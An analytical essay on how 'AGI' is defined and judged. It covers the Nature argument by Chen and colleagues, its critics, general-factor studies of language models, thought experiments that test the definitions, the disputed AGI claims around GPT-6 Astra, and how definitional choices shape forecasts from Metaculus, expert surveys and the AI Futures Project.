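In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence. As Daily Nous reports, they start from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They don't think there is a sharp threshold, but they consider it clear that people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

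Their main argument is that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and didn't require the third because hardly anyone reaches it. The machine proof for the Navier–Stokes problem seven months later looks like evidence at the third level, at least in mathematics.

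Chen and his co-authors reject learning speed as a requirement. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard is just as good as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but if they had only a few days to learn an unfamiliar game, most people would expect the one who took a year to do better.

Some published replies concern shifts in wording. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", though its bigger objection is to the question itself. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed another shift. Chen and his co-authors start with a definition that uses human tasks as the standard, but they call it a bias in favor of humans when critics say that some of those tasks require a body. Story's objection seems right. They could avoid it by stating from the start that bodily tasks don't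 count, but they would then have to explain why.

Other critics reject the comparison with people. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the example of an apple in a grocery store. A quick look is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. He argues that what we infer from the behavior of people and computers should likewise depend on what we know about how they came to behave that way. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence from a machine. Maudlin goes further and says that no output could be enough by itself, because a table like Block's could produce the same output without any intelligence. But that is only a reason to rule out such tables, and we already know language models don't work that way.

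Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, says that only the human mind is a black box, because we know that a language model works by statistical prediction. He thinks this explains the model's behavior without any need for intelligence. He would accept a machine as an AGI only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it did. This test seems too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of brain cells, people would fail it too, without becoming any less intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts words also doesn't tell us how it finds a proof. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

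In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that good test results can come from processes that don't generalize. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts in cases where people withheld judgment because there was too little evidence.

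The second example is more worrying, because a system that doesn't recognize when it lacks evidence may do well on a test and badly at work. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which depends only on behavior, as one of the original standards that language models fail to meet. Anyone who accepts that definition can object that a model fails in too many environments, but not that it succeeds in the wrong way.

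They also play down the mathematical results of early 2026, which they attribute to searching and recombining known techniques on problems that were sometimes merely obscure. That was a fair point about some of the problems, but Navier–Stokes is neither obscure nor easy. A proof does less to answer their complaints about reliability and long projects.

Someone can also accept that language models are general and still deny that they are AGI. In January 2026, a month after describing large AI models as approximate Turing machines, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). He evidently thinks AGI requires a higher level of ability as well as breadth.

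### The general factor

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" to mean *g*, the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904 after comparing schoolchildren's results in several subjects. In a typical set of tests, *g* accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in people's scores.

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts *g* as a summary of test scores but calls the idea of general intelligence meaningless as a goal for engineers. He compares *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful measure of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves.

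Several researchers have looked for a similar factor in machines. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analyzed the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation, and larger models tended to score higher on it, with a correlation of 0.49. Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) again found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, along with a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. By contrast, Ryan Burnell and three colleagues (2023) needed three factors to explain the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. They identified these as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling.

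The 85% figure is about twice the usual one for people, but it doesn't mean that language models are twice as general. The strength of a common factor depends on who or what is in the sample. If a psychologist tested toddlers and adults together, the adults would do better at nearly everything, and age would produce a very strong common factor. Leaderboards similarly mix small models with ones that have had far more training.

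This effect can be large. Suppose half the models in a sample are small and score either 30 or 50 on each of two tests, with a separate coin toss deciding each score. The other half are large and score either 70 or 90 in the same way. Scores on the two tests are then uncorrelated among models of the same size, but have a correlation of 0.8 across the whole sample.

Other features of the models and tests could have the same effect. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, so they share strengths and weaknesses. Most of the tests are in written English, and a model that misreads multiple-choice instructions will do badly on every test that uses them. Developers also try to raise their models' scores on all the popular tests, sometimes by training on similar questions. People's scores can be misleading too, and psychologists still disagree about what causes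 *g*, but people aren't designed to do well on a particular set of tests.

Even a real common factor would describe how systems differ from one another, not how general any one of them is. Suppose researchers tested 100 pocket calculators, some with failing batteries, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The ones with bad batteries would do worse at all four, and a single factor would explain nearly all the variation, yet none of the calculators could do anything beyond arithmetic. To learn how general one machine is, researchers could teach it something new and see what else improves. For example, they could test whether a model that has learned to spot mistakes in contracts also gets better at spotting them in building plans.

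## Where do the definitions disagree about the same system?

You can test a definition by looking for cases where it gives a strange result. The table applies a simple version of each kind of definition to six cases. The task-based version comes from OpenAI's charter and requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The learning-speed version is ARC Prize's short definition, which requires "the learning efficiency of humans". The generality version requires one system that can handle an open-ended range of problems, at any level of performance. Three of the cases are people, so for them the question is whether a machine with the same abilities would be an AGI.

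| Case | Task-based | Learning-speed | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with a stored answer for every question | Yes, for typed work | No, but it may seem to learn | Yes, up to a length limit |
| Specialist programs behind a switchboard | Yes | No | No |
| Program that learns one family of puzzles as fast as a person | No | Yes, read literally | No |
| Newborn child | No | Only over many years | Not yet |
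| Ordinary adult | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adult who forgets each lesson after an hour | No | Only for short lessons | Yes |

### A stored answer for every question

Ned Block's imaginary machine looks up its replies in a table that covers every possible conversation up to a certain length. If the replies were as good as an expert's, the machine could do any job that consists of answering typed questions. But Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, because the people who wrote the replies had done all the thinking.

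The machine could also fool someone testing how fast it learns. In some of the stored conversations, the user explains a new card game and then plays it, and the table contains good moves for the machine to make. An examiner who saw only the transcript would conclude that the machine had learned the game in minutes.

Chollet's formula captures the difference because it counts built-in knowledge. In the earlier card-game example, a player who began with only a basic idea of cards and turns scored 1.2. If a machine's table already held everything it needed to play, P would be 1 and E would be 0. With the same skill and generalization difficulty, the machine would score 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 1, or 0.48, which is well below the learner's score but above zero. An examiner could calculate this score only by knowing what was in the table.

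People who define intelligence by behavior can reply more simply that a definition can exclude such machines by requiring a system to keep responding sensibly however long the conversation lasts. A machine with an answer for every one-hour conversation has no answer stored for the 61st minute, while a person can carry on. Nobody could build the full table, so Block's example is a problem for definitions that claim to state what intelligence is, but much less of a problem for judging a real product, where the realistic danger is that a model has memorized the answers to a popular benchmark.

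### Specialists behind a switchboard

Suppose a company builds 1,000 programs, each excellent at one task, and a switchboard that sends each request to the right program. If the programs together cover most paid work, the collection meets the charter's definition, which refers to "systems" in the plural. This may not be a loophole, since Aguilera Briones describes economic definitions as covering "a system, or collection of systems". But none of the programs can learn a 1,001st task, so a task-based definition can include something that isn't general. The example is much like MIRI's "Kludge AI".

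Such a collection would also do poorly on work that mixes its skills. A housing adviser might have to translate a lease, check the sums in it and explain it to an anxious tenant. There are 499,500 pairs of skills in a set of 1,000, and about 166 million groups of three. No company could write a separate program for each combination, and a switchboard that only forwards requests can't combine the skills.

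Defenders of task-based definitions can deal with this by using tasks that the builders didn't know about in advance. They shouldn't also ban specialized parts. Human brains have specialized regions, and Musser notes that language models can call on other programs where they are weak. If a switchboard could divide an unfamiliar problem into parts, choose a program for each and notice when the answers didn't fit together, the whole system might well be general, with most of its intelligence in the switchboard.

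### A program that learns only one kind of puzzle

The learning-speed definition has the opposite weakness. A program that learns each new sliding-block puzzle as quickly as a person does, but can learn nothing else, meets the short definition, as does the machine that could learn only board games. Frieder's entry for the ARC-AGI-3 contest, which he built for one kind of game, is fairly close to a real example.

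Chollet's formula avoids this mistake if its scope is wide enough. Suppose the scope includes 100 equally important kinds of task, and the program scores 1.2 on puzzles and zero on the other 99. Its average is 0.012, compared with 1.2 if the scope includes only puzzles. Fast learning therefore implies generality only under a definition that covers a wide range of skills, such as ARC Prize's longer one.

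A practical test can include only a small sample of those skills. Aguilera Briones reports the criticism that the ARC benchmarks may measure a talent for one class of abstract puzzle, and the reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap. That reply explains why failure matters, since a system that can't do easy puzzles lacks something most people have, but a system that can do them may still lack a great deal.

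### A newborn and an ordinary adult

A newborn child can't do a job or solve many problems, so the task-based and generality definitions both exclude it. The learning-speed definition might include it, depending on how long the test lasts. If a newborn and an adult took the same three-week course in running a shop, only the adult would learn to run one. Given 20 years, the newborn would probably learn to run a shop, speak a language and do many other things.

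Defenders of the learning-speed definition can allow for a long upbringing, but then they should allow machines one too. An untrained network would count as an AGI on its first day if it would learn as much as a child from a similar upbringing, though nobody could confirm this until years later. It seems more natural to say that a newborn will develop general intelligence but doesn't have it yet.

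The ordinary adult is a bigger problem for task-based definitions, since no one person can do most jobs. Defenders can allow time for training. They can also require only what a typical adult can do, but then a system could qualify without being able to replace many specialists.

### Learning without remembering

A hypothetical woman learns a new game or filing system as quickly as anyone, but an hour later has forgotten all of it. Her condition is worse than that of Henry Molaison, a patient who could form almost no new memories of facts or events but could still retain a skill. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he improved over three days at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although he didn't remember practicing.

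The woman would do well on any learning test that lasted less than an hour. But American diplomats need at least 600 hours of classes to learn Spanish, and she would keep forgetting what she had learned. ARC Prize's longer definition doesn't mention memory, but she fails it because Spanish is a skill that people can acquire and she can't. Its defenders could make the need for memory explicit by testing each skill again after a month.

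A drawback of that amendment is that it denies general intelligence to someone who can't store new memories but can reason about almost any problem put in front of her. The generality version includes her. The battery from Hendrycks and colleagues would give her no points for storing memories, so she couldn't reach the 100% that they require.

A language model whose weights stay fixed is in a similar position, and developers try to help it with saved notes. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or on a scratchpad. He cares whether it can learn from people and adapt to what they need. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about a man with Alzheimer's disease, whose notebook of addresses they thought did the same job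 for him as memory does for other people. That seems right for an address, but a notebook full of Spanish grammar wouldn't make the woman fluent.

These amendments bring the definitions closer together. A task-based definition that uses unfamiliar tasks and allows time for training largely tests learning. A learning-speed definition that covers many skills and requires a retest a month later has to include a long list of tasks.

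### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

The statements about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were much vaguer than any of these versions. At a press briefing before the launch, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it wasn't unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He also predicted that people would look back on this period, and perhaps this model, as the time when AGI was created. In the Stratechery interview, he said only that one of three models, the previous one, Astra or the next, would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

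Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about history, not a claim that Astra had passed a test. He compares it to saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era, even though it lacked many features of later phones. That is probably the fairest reading, but it makes the claim hard to test, because whether it is true depends on what people will say in a few years.

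Under the terms that Aguilera Briones describes, a declaration of AGI would once have ended some of Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. At first, it was apparently up to OpenAI to decide when AGI had been reached. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration, and in April 2026 they stopped linking the remaining payments to technological milestones. By September, Brockman could talk about an AGI era without starting a contract dispute.

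Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Crusoe built OpenAI's data center there. Nvidia supplied the chips for training Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This financial interest is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, though, as The Next Web points out, it doesn't make his claim false.

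*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang had declared AGI at least twice before. In March he defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a test he didn't mention in September. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this was hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, had done it. Even then it would be a single feat that depended partly on luck and publicity.

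On an earnings call shortly before Astra's release, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, TechSpot reports. The second remark makes little sense under the generality definition, because a system that is intelligent only at certain tasks is usually called narrow AI.

### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

Since neither man had named a test, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra with many tests that researchers had proposed. They include the imitation game, the coffee test, the robot student test, Nilsson's employment test, newer benchmarks for AI agents, and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. The comparison's only evidence for the imitation game and the Lovelace test comes from earlier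 GPT models.

Astra's results on the tests it did take vary widely. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Its score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness. These percentages don't mean that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a command line, because the tests differ in difficulty and most have no human score.

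The AGI Society concludes that the results are evidence about Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but that nobody has directly tested it on others. This conclusion is modest but more specific than either executive's claim. Someone who cares mainly about typed problem solving therefore has much more evidence to go on than someone who wants to see a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

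### Marcus's reply and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the reply. Marcus referred people to ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI.

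*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They say four of the tasks could be expected of ordinary adults, two are expert work and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They don't say which tasks belong to which group, but the order of their list suggests the following grouping.

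| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write an accurate short biography or obituary; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write an Oscar-caliber screenplay; make a Nobel-caliber discovery; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

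Ten completely separate systems can't win the bet, which rules out simply routing each task to its own system. The developers may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost, which Marcus and Brundage suggest is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They left out physical tasks, partly because they didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

Someone who could do everything expected of both an ordinary adult and an expert would complete only six tasks. Passing takes eight, so a system needs at least two from the last group, which hardly any individual could manage. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. The first objection seems right, but the second is weaker because the bet is older than both Astra and "A Definition of AGI", the 2025 proposal by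 Hendrycks, Marcus and others.

Roytburg introduces the tasks as things that a well-educated adult can do, and gives writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay as an example. She then quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who says that "by that standard" AGI has not arrived. That standard combines the abilities of a well-educated adult with those of an Oscar-caliber screenwriter, which are very different. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their reference human, but they don't require Oscar-caliber writing.

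0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an unsigned news summary, says Marcus credited Astra with only one or two of the ten tasks. The most likely candidates are the video game task, given the ARC-AGI-3 result, and the proof conversion task, since OpenAI used Astra to convert its Navier–Stokes proof into a computer-checkable form. That one proof doesn't meet the bet's rules, which require 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

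Even if that count is right, it doesn't show that Astra lacks general intelligence, because most people would also fail eight of these tasks. Success at those eight would be impressive evidence of general intelligence, but the four ordinary tasks are a better test of whether Astra has reached a human level. If it can't follow a film that most adults can follow, it has a real gap in its abilities.

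### Other objections

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His challenge is easier to check than most of the claims, and it resembles Chollet's criterion of looking for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra has matched every human cognitive ability, but not the claim that it meets a definition requiring only the ability to do most jobs or solve a wide range of problems.

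Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions themselves. She argued that the phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, so it undervalues things such as care and ethical judgment. OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans it meant, at what, and with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is an AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. But that reason supports a slightly different conclusion, that nobody can show whether Astra is an AGI or not.

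Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' warning that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimization. That may be true of some benchmarks, but it doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3 very well, because the official prompt contains almost no information about the games.

Halperin's objection came from asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. GPT-5.6 is an earlier model than Astra, and Brockman emphasized that Astra is better at operating a computer. Still, the example shows that a system can complete a task without being able to do it unsupervised. The charter's definition calls for "highly autonomous" systems, so it would presumably not count a success that required three hours of supervision.

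### One claim under rival definitions

Aguilera Briones studied such disagreements more systematically in June 2026, before Astra's release, by applying several kinds of definition to one typical argument that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The wording is a composite of claims people made between 2023 and 2025.

| What the definition counts | Example | Is the claim right? |
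|---|---|---|
| Better results than people on chosen tasks | A composite of popular definitions | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Ability to replace workers | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of performance and generality | Morris and her team | No |
| A person's full range of abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | No |
| Efficient learning of new skills | Chollet | No |
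| Nothing, because intelligence depends on values | Critics of a single definition | No verdict |

Only the first kind of definition supported the claim. The second, third and fourth rows are also largely about tasks, so the results don't divide neatly between task-based and learning-based definitions. The first row differs in that the person making the claim can choose which tasks to include.

The argument is persuasive partly because its reference to a well-educated adult sounds like the standard from Hendrycks and colleagues. But they require a system to match such a person in all ten areas, while the argument's standard is beating the person on many separate tasks. A system that wrote better essays than most graduates but forgot every conversation could meet the argument's standard without meeting theirs.

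Aguilera Briones also rated how well each kind of definition could settle a public dispute. The first kind did worst of the five that set a standard. It received low ratings for breadth, for specifying whether a system must act independently, for specifying which humans to compare it with, and for keeping the same standard over time. Its supporters can reply that the stricter definitions require too much of a system that already does much of what educated adults do for a living. Aguilera Briones considers this a legitimate argument about which definition to adopt, but wants people to make it openly instead of treating the choice as settled.

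The study has serious limits, most of which Aguilera Briones states. One person chose the definitions, grouped them and assigned all the ratings. No independent raters have checked whether they would get the same results, and nobody has tried the method on claims that someone else selected. A second grouping, also designed by Aguilera Briones, produced the same basic disagreement.

The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025, and it has changed most for the definition based on learning. Aguilera Briones relied on the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, but machines have since done far better on that benchmark and on the newer games. Low scores on these benchmarks are therefore no longer a reason to reject the claim, although ARC Prize can still object that the games cover too few skills. The other two negative verdicts are harder to update because newer models seem to have no official scores under either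 definition.

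## How does the choice of definition change forecasts?

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI, or a claim that it has arrived, without knowing what would count as AGI. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027", but didn't define the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score it. Benaich scores his predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But at the end of 2027 the AGI prediction may well be right under some definitions and wrong under others.

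Other forecasts range from 2027 to 2116. Some of that range comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it comes from people forecasting different events.

### A question in four parts

About 1,700 people have answered *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a question that opened on the forecasting site Metaculus in January 2020. According to the copy in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a single system has to do four things:

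- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner contest's silver prize, which was for text-only conversation;
- score at least 90% on a test of Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to;
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions exam, using only pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
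- learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to do things like explain its exam answers or describe what it sees in the game. This rule excludes a bundle of separate programs like MIRI's "Kludge AI".

The first two conditions concern only performance, and developers can use as much training as they like to meet them. The last two limit experience, so the question mixes a task-based definition with a learning-speed one. The limit on play was demanding in 2020, when researchers commonly let a program play an Atari game for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours at 60 frames a second.

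Both limits still leave room for other preparation. A system can practice on any number of other mathematics problems, so the SAT rule mainly stops it from getting used to that exam. The 100-hour limit covers playing but not reading, so a language model that has read guides to Montezuma's Revenge may know the layout of the rooms before it starts playing. Chollet would count that knowledge among its priors.

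The SAT rule could also disqualify a model that can prove famous theorems, because a model trained on much of the web has presumably seen more than ten of the many SAT exams online. To meet the rule, a company might have to remove the exams from its data and train a model again, which it has little reason to do. Forecasters therefore have to guess whether anyone will do this, as well as what AI will be able to do.

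Requiring four conditions also makes the forecast date later, since a system qualifies only when it meets the last of them. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met by the end of 2028, and the four are independent, the chance that all four are met by then is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Progress on one condition probably makes the others more likely to be met, so the figure should be higher. Still, a forecaster could consistently expect each condition to be met by the end of 2028 but not expect all four to be met until later.

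### The stricter question

In August 2020 Metaculus opened a second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, without the word "weakly". Manifold copied it under the same title for people to bet on with play money. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test that can include pictures and sound, with judges who ask difficult questions to expose it. It also has to control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, do well on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt.

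None of these conditions limits how much experience the AI can use, so the stricter question is entirely task-based. An AI that learned new games ten times faster than today's would bring the date closer only if its faster learning also helped with one of the four tests, whereas a better robot hand might help directly. The two questions also use different human standards. The weak question's author thought a typical college-educated person could easily do everything on the list, although only a quarter of students who take the SAT reach the required score. The stricter question requires only that "at least some humans" can do each thing.

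The table shows how the median forecasts moved in 2025. Half of the predicted probability falls before the median date and half after it.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |

Both dates moved back while models were improving quickly. One reason may be that the remaining conditions had little to do with what developers were working on. When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was October 18, 2025. A Manifold trader bet on "no" because of the Montezuma's Revenge condition and the rule about a single system. Dates also tend to slip while a question stays open, because forecasters have to move the probability they gave to past dates onto later ones.

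Neither question had resolved by late October 2025, and there seems to be no report that either has resolved since. The lack of a resolution doesn't show that no system could pass. For example, language models can already do well in short Turing tests, but none can win a Loebner prize because the contest no longer exists.

Another Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), limits play to half an hour, 1/200 of what the weak question allows. When 62 people had answered it, their estimate was April 2026. This question isolates learning speed better than the weak question does, but it covers only one game.

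### What researchers have predicted

AI researchers' forecasts can shift by decades depending on the wording. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but thought it would take about 120 years to automate every job. The median forecasts for individual tasks were 2026 for writing high-school essays, 2027 for driving a truck, 2049 for writing a bestseller and 2053 for working as a surgeon.

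The gap persisted in 2023, when Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers. Aguilera Briones reports that they gave a 10% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. For the full automation of labor, they didn't give a 50% chance until 2116.

Those two dates are 69 years apart, yet the events are almost the same. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. Slow adoption doesn't explain the difference, because both questions asked what would be feasible. Respondents answered the question about all jobs after thinking about particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of harder cases. Neither 2047 nor 2116 can be taken as a settled expert view of when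 AGI will arrive.

A newer survey uses a much more detailed definition. In April and May 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about a commercially available system that can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The system is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise as AI tools make them better at their jobs.

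The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date for it was 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, gave the same probability and a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it doesn't show that experts expect AGI by 2050. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, the overall chance by 2050 is half of that, or 40%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

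The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI could complete with 80% reliability software tasks that would take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organization METR had already reported a model that reached 3.1 hours.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This is a reason to suspect that LEAP's dates are too late, though forecasting a few benchmarks over 18 months is very different from forecasting the automation of every office job.

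### Forecasting particular abilities

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", gives separate forecasts for several abilities, some of which it defines by what a company would choose. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company with one would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

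*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) explains that only a TED-AI has to be general, and that this is what the group means by AGI. An AI could be superhuman at research and still be very bad at tax law.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

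The main new evidence was METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Their simplest method, which extends the recent trend in a straight line, forecasts a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 even if automation doesn't speed up progress any further.

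Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, not about reaching TED-AI. Getting from automated AI research to TED-AI may require data from other fields that is slow to collect. Anyone who already doubted that step can accept METR's findings and still expect TED-AI to take much longer. This objection seems right, and it illustrates why separate definitions are useful. If Lifland and colleagues had given a single date for "AGI", readers couldn't have seen which part of the forecast the new evidence supported.

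Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He adds that people use "timelines" to mean the time until very different events, including a new ability, an effect on the physical world, the point after which humans can no longer change course, and human extinction.

Even one forecaster's record can mix predictions of different events. In the AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's forecasts, his median date for AGI moved from 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then to December 2030 by January 2026. But the 2018 forecast was for machines matching human intelligence, one from 2020 was for a "point of no return", and one from 2023 was for automating 99% of fully remote jobs. The general movement is probably real, but a change of a year or two could reflect a change of question.

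### When the definitions nearly agree

Definitions don't explain every difference between forecasts. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was December 2030, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was January 2035. A few months later, LEAP's experts gave 2050 for a fairly similar event. LEAP's standard is easier in one respect, because it compares AI with the 90th percentile of professionals rather than the very best experts. It also limits the cost and requires a panel to agree, but it would be surprising if those conditions alone added 15 or 20 years.

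Some forecasters seem to disagree about the world itself, so a better definition of AGI would help them see where they disagree but not who is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect AI to do very well on benchmarks but still expect human-level machines to take decades, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward such machines. It considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

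The question is whether the label "AGI" still adds anything once the event has been described.

### Should forecasters drop the word?

Shortly before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Within days, Brockman was talking about the AGI era. Altman's remarks appear in Hermes (2026), *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, an AI-written blog post based partly on the Guardian's reporting.

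Altman still used the word himself. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that at about the same time he told *Time* that OpenAI wasn't quite at AGI. He expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there, but that percentage means very little unless he can say what 100% would be.

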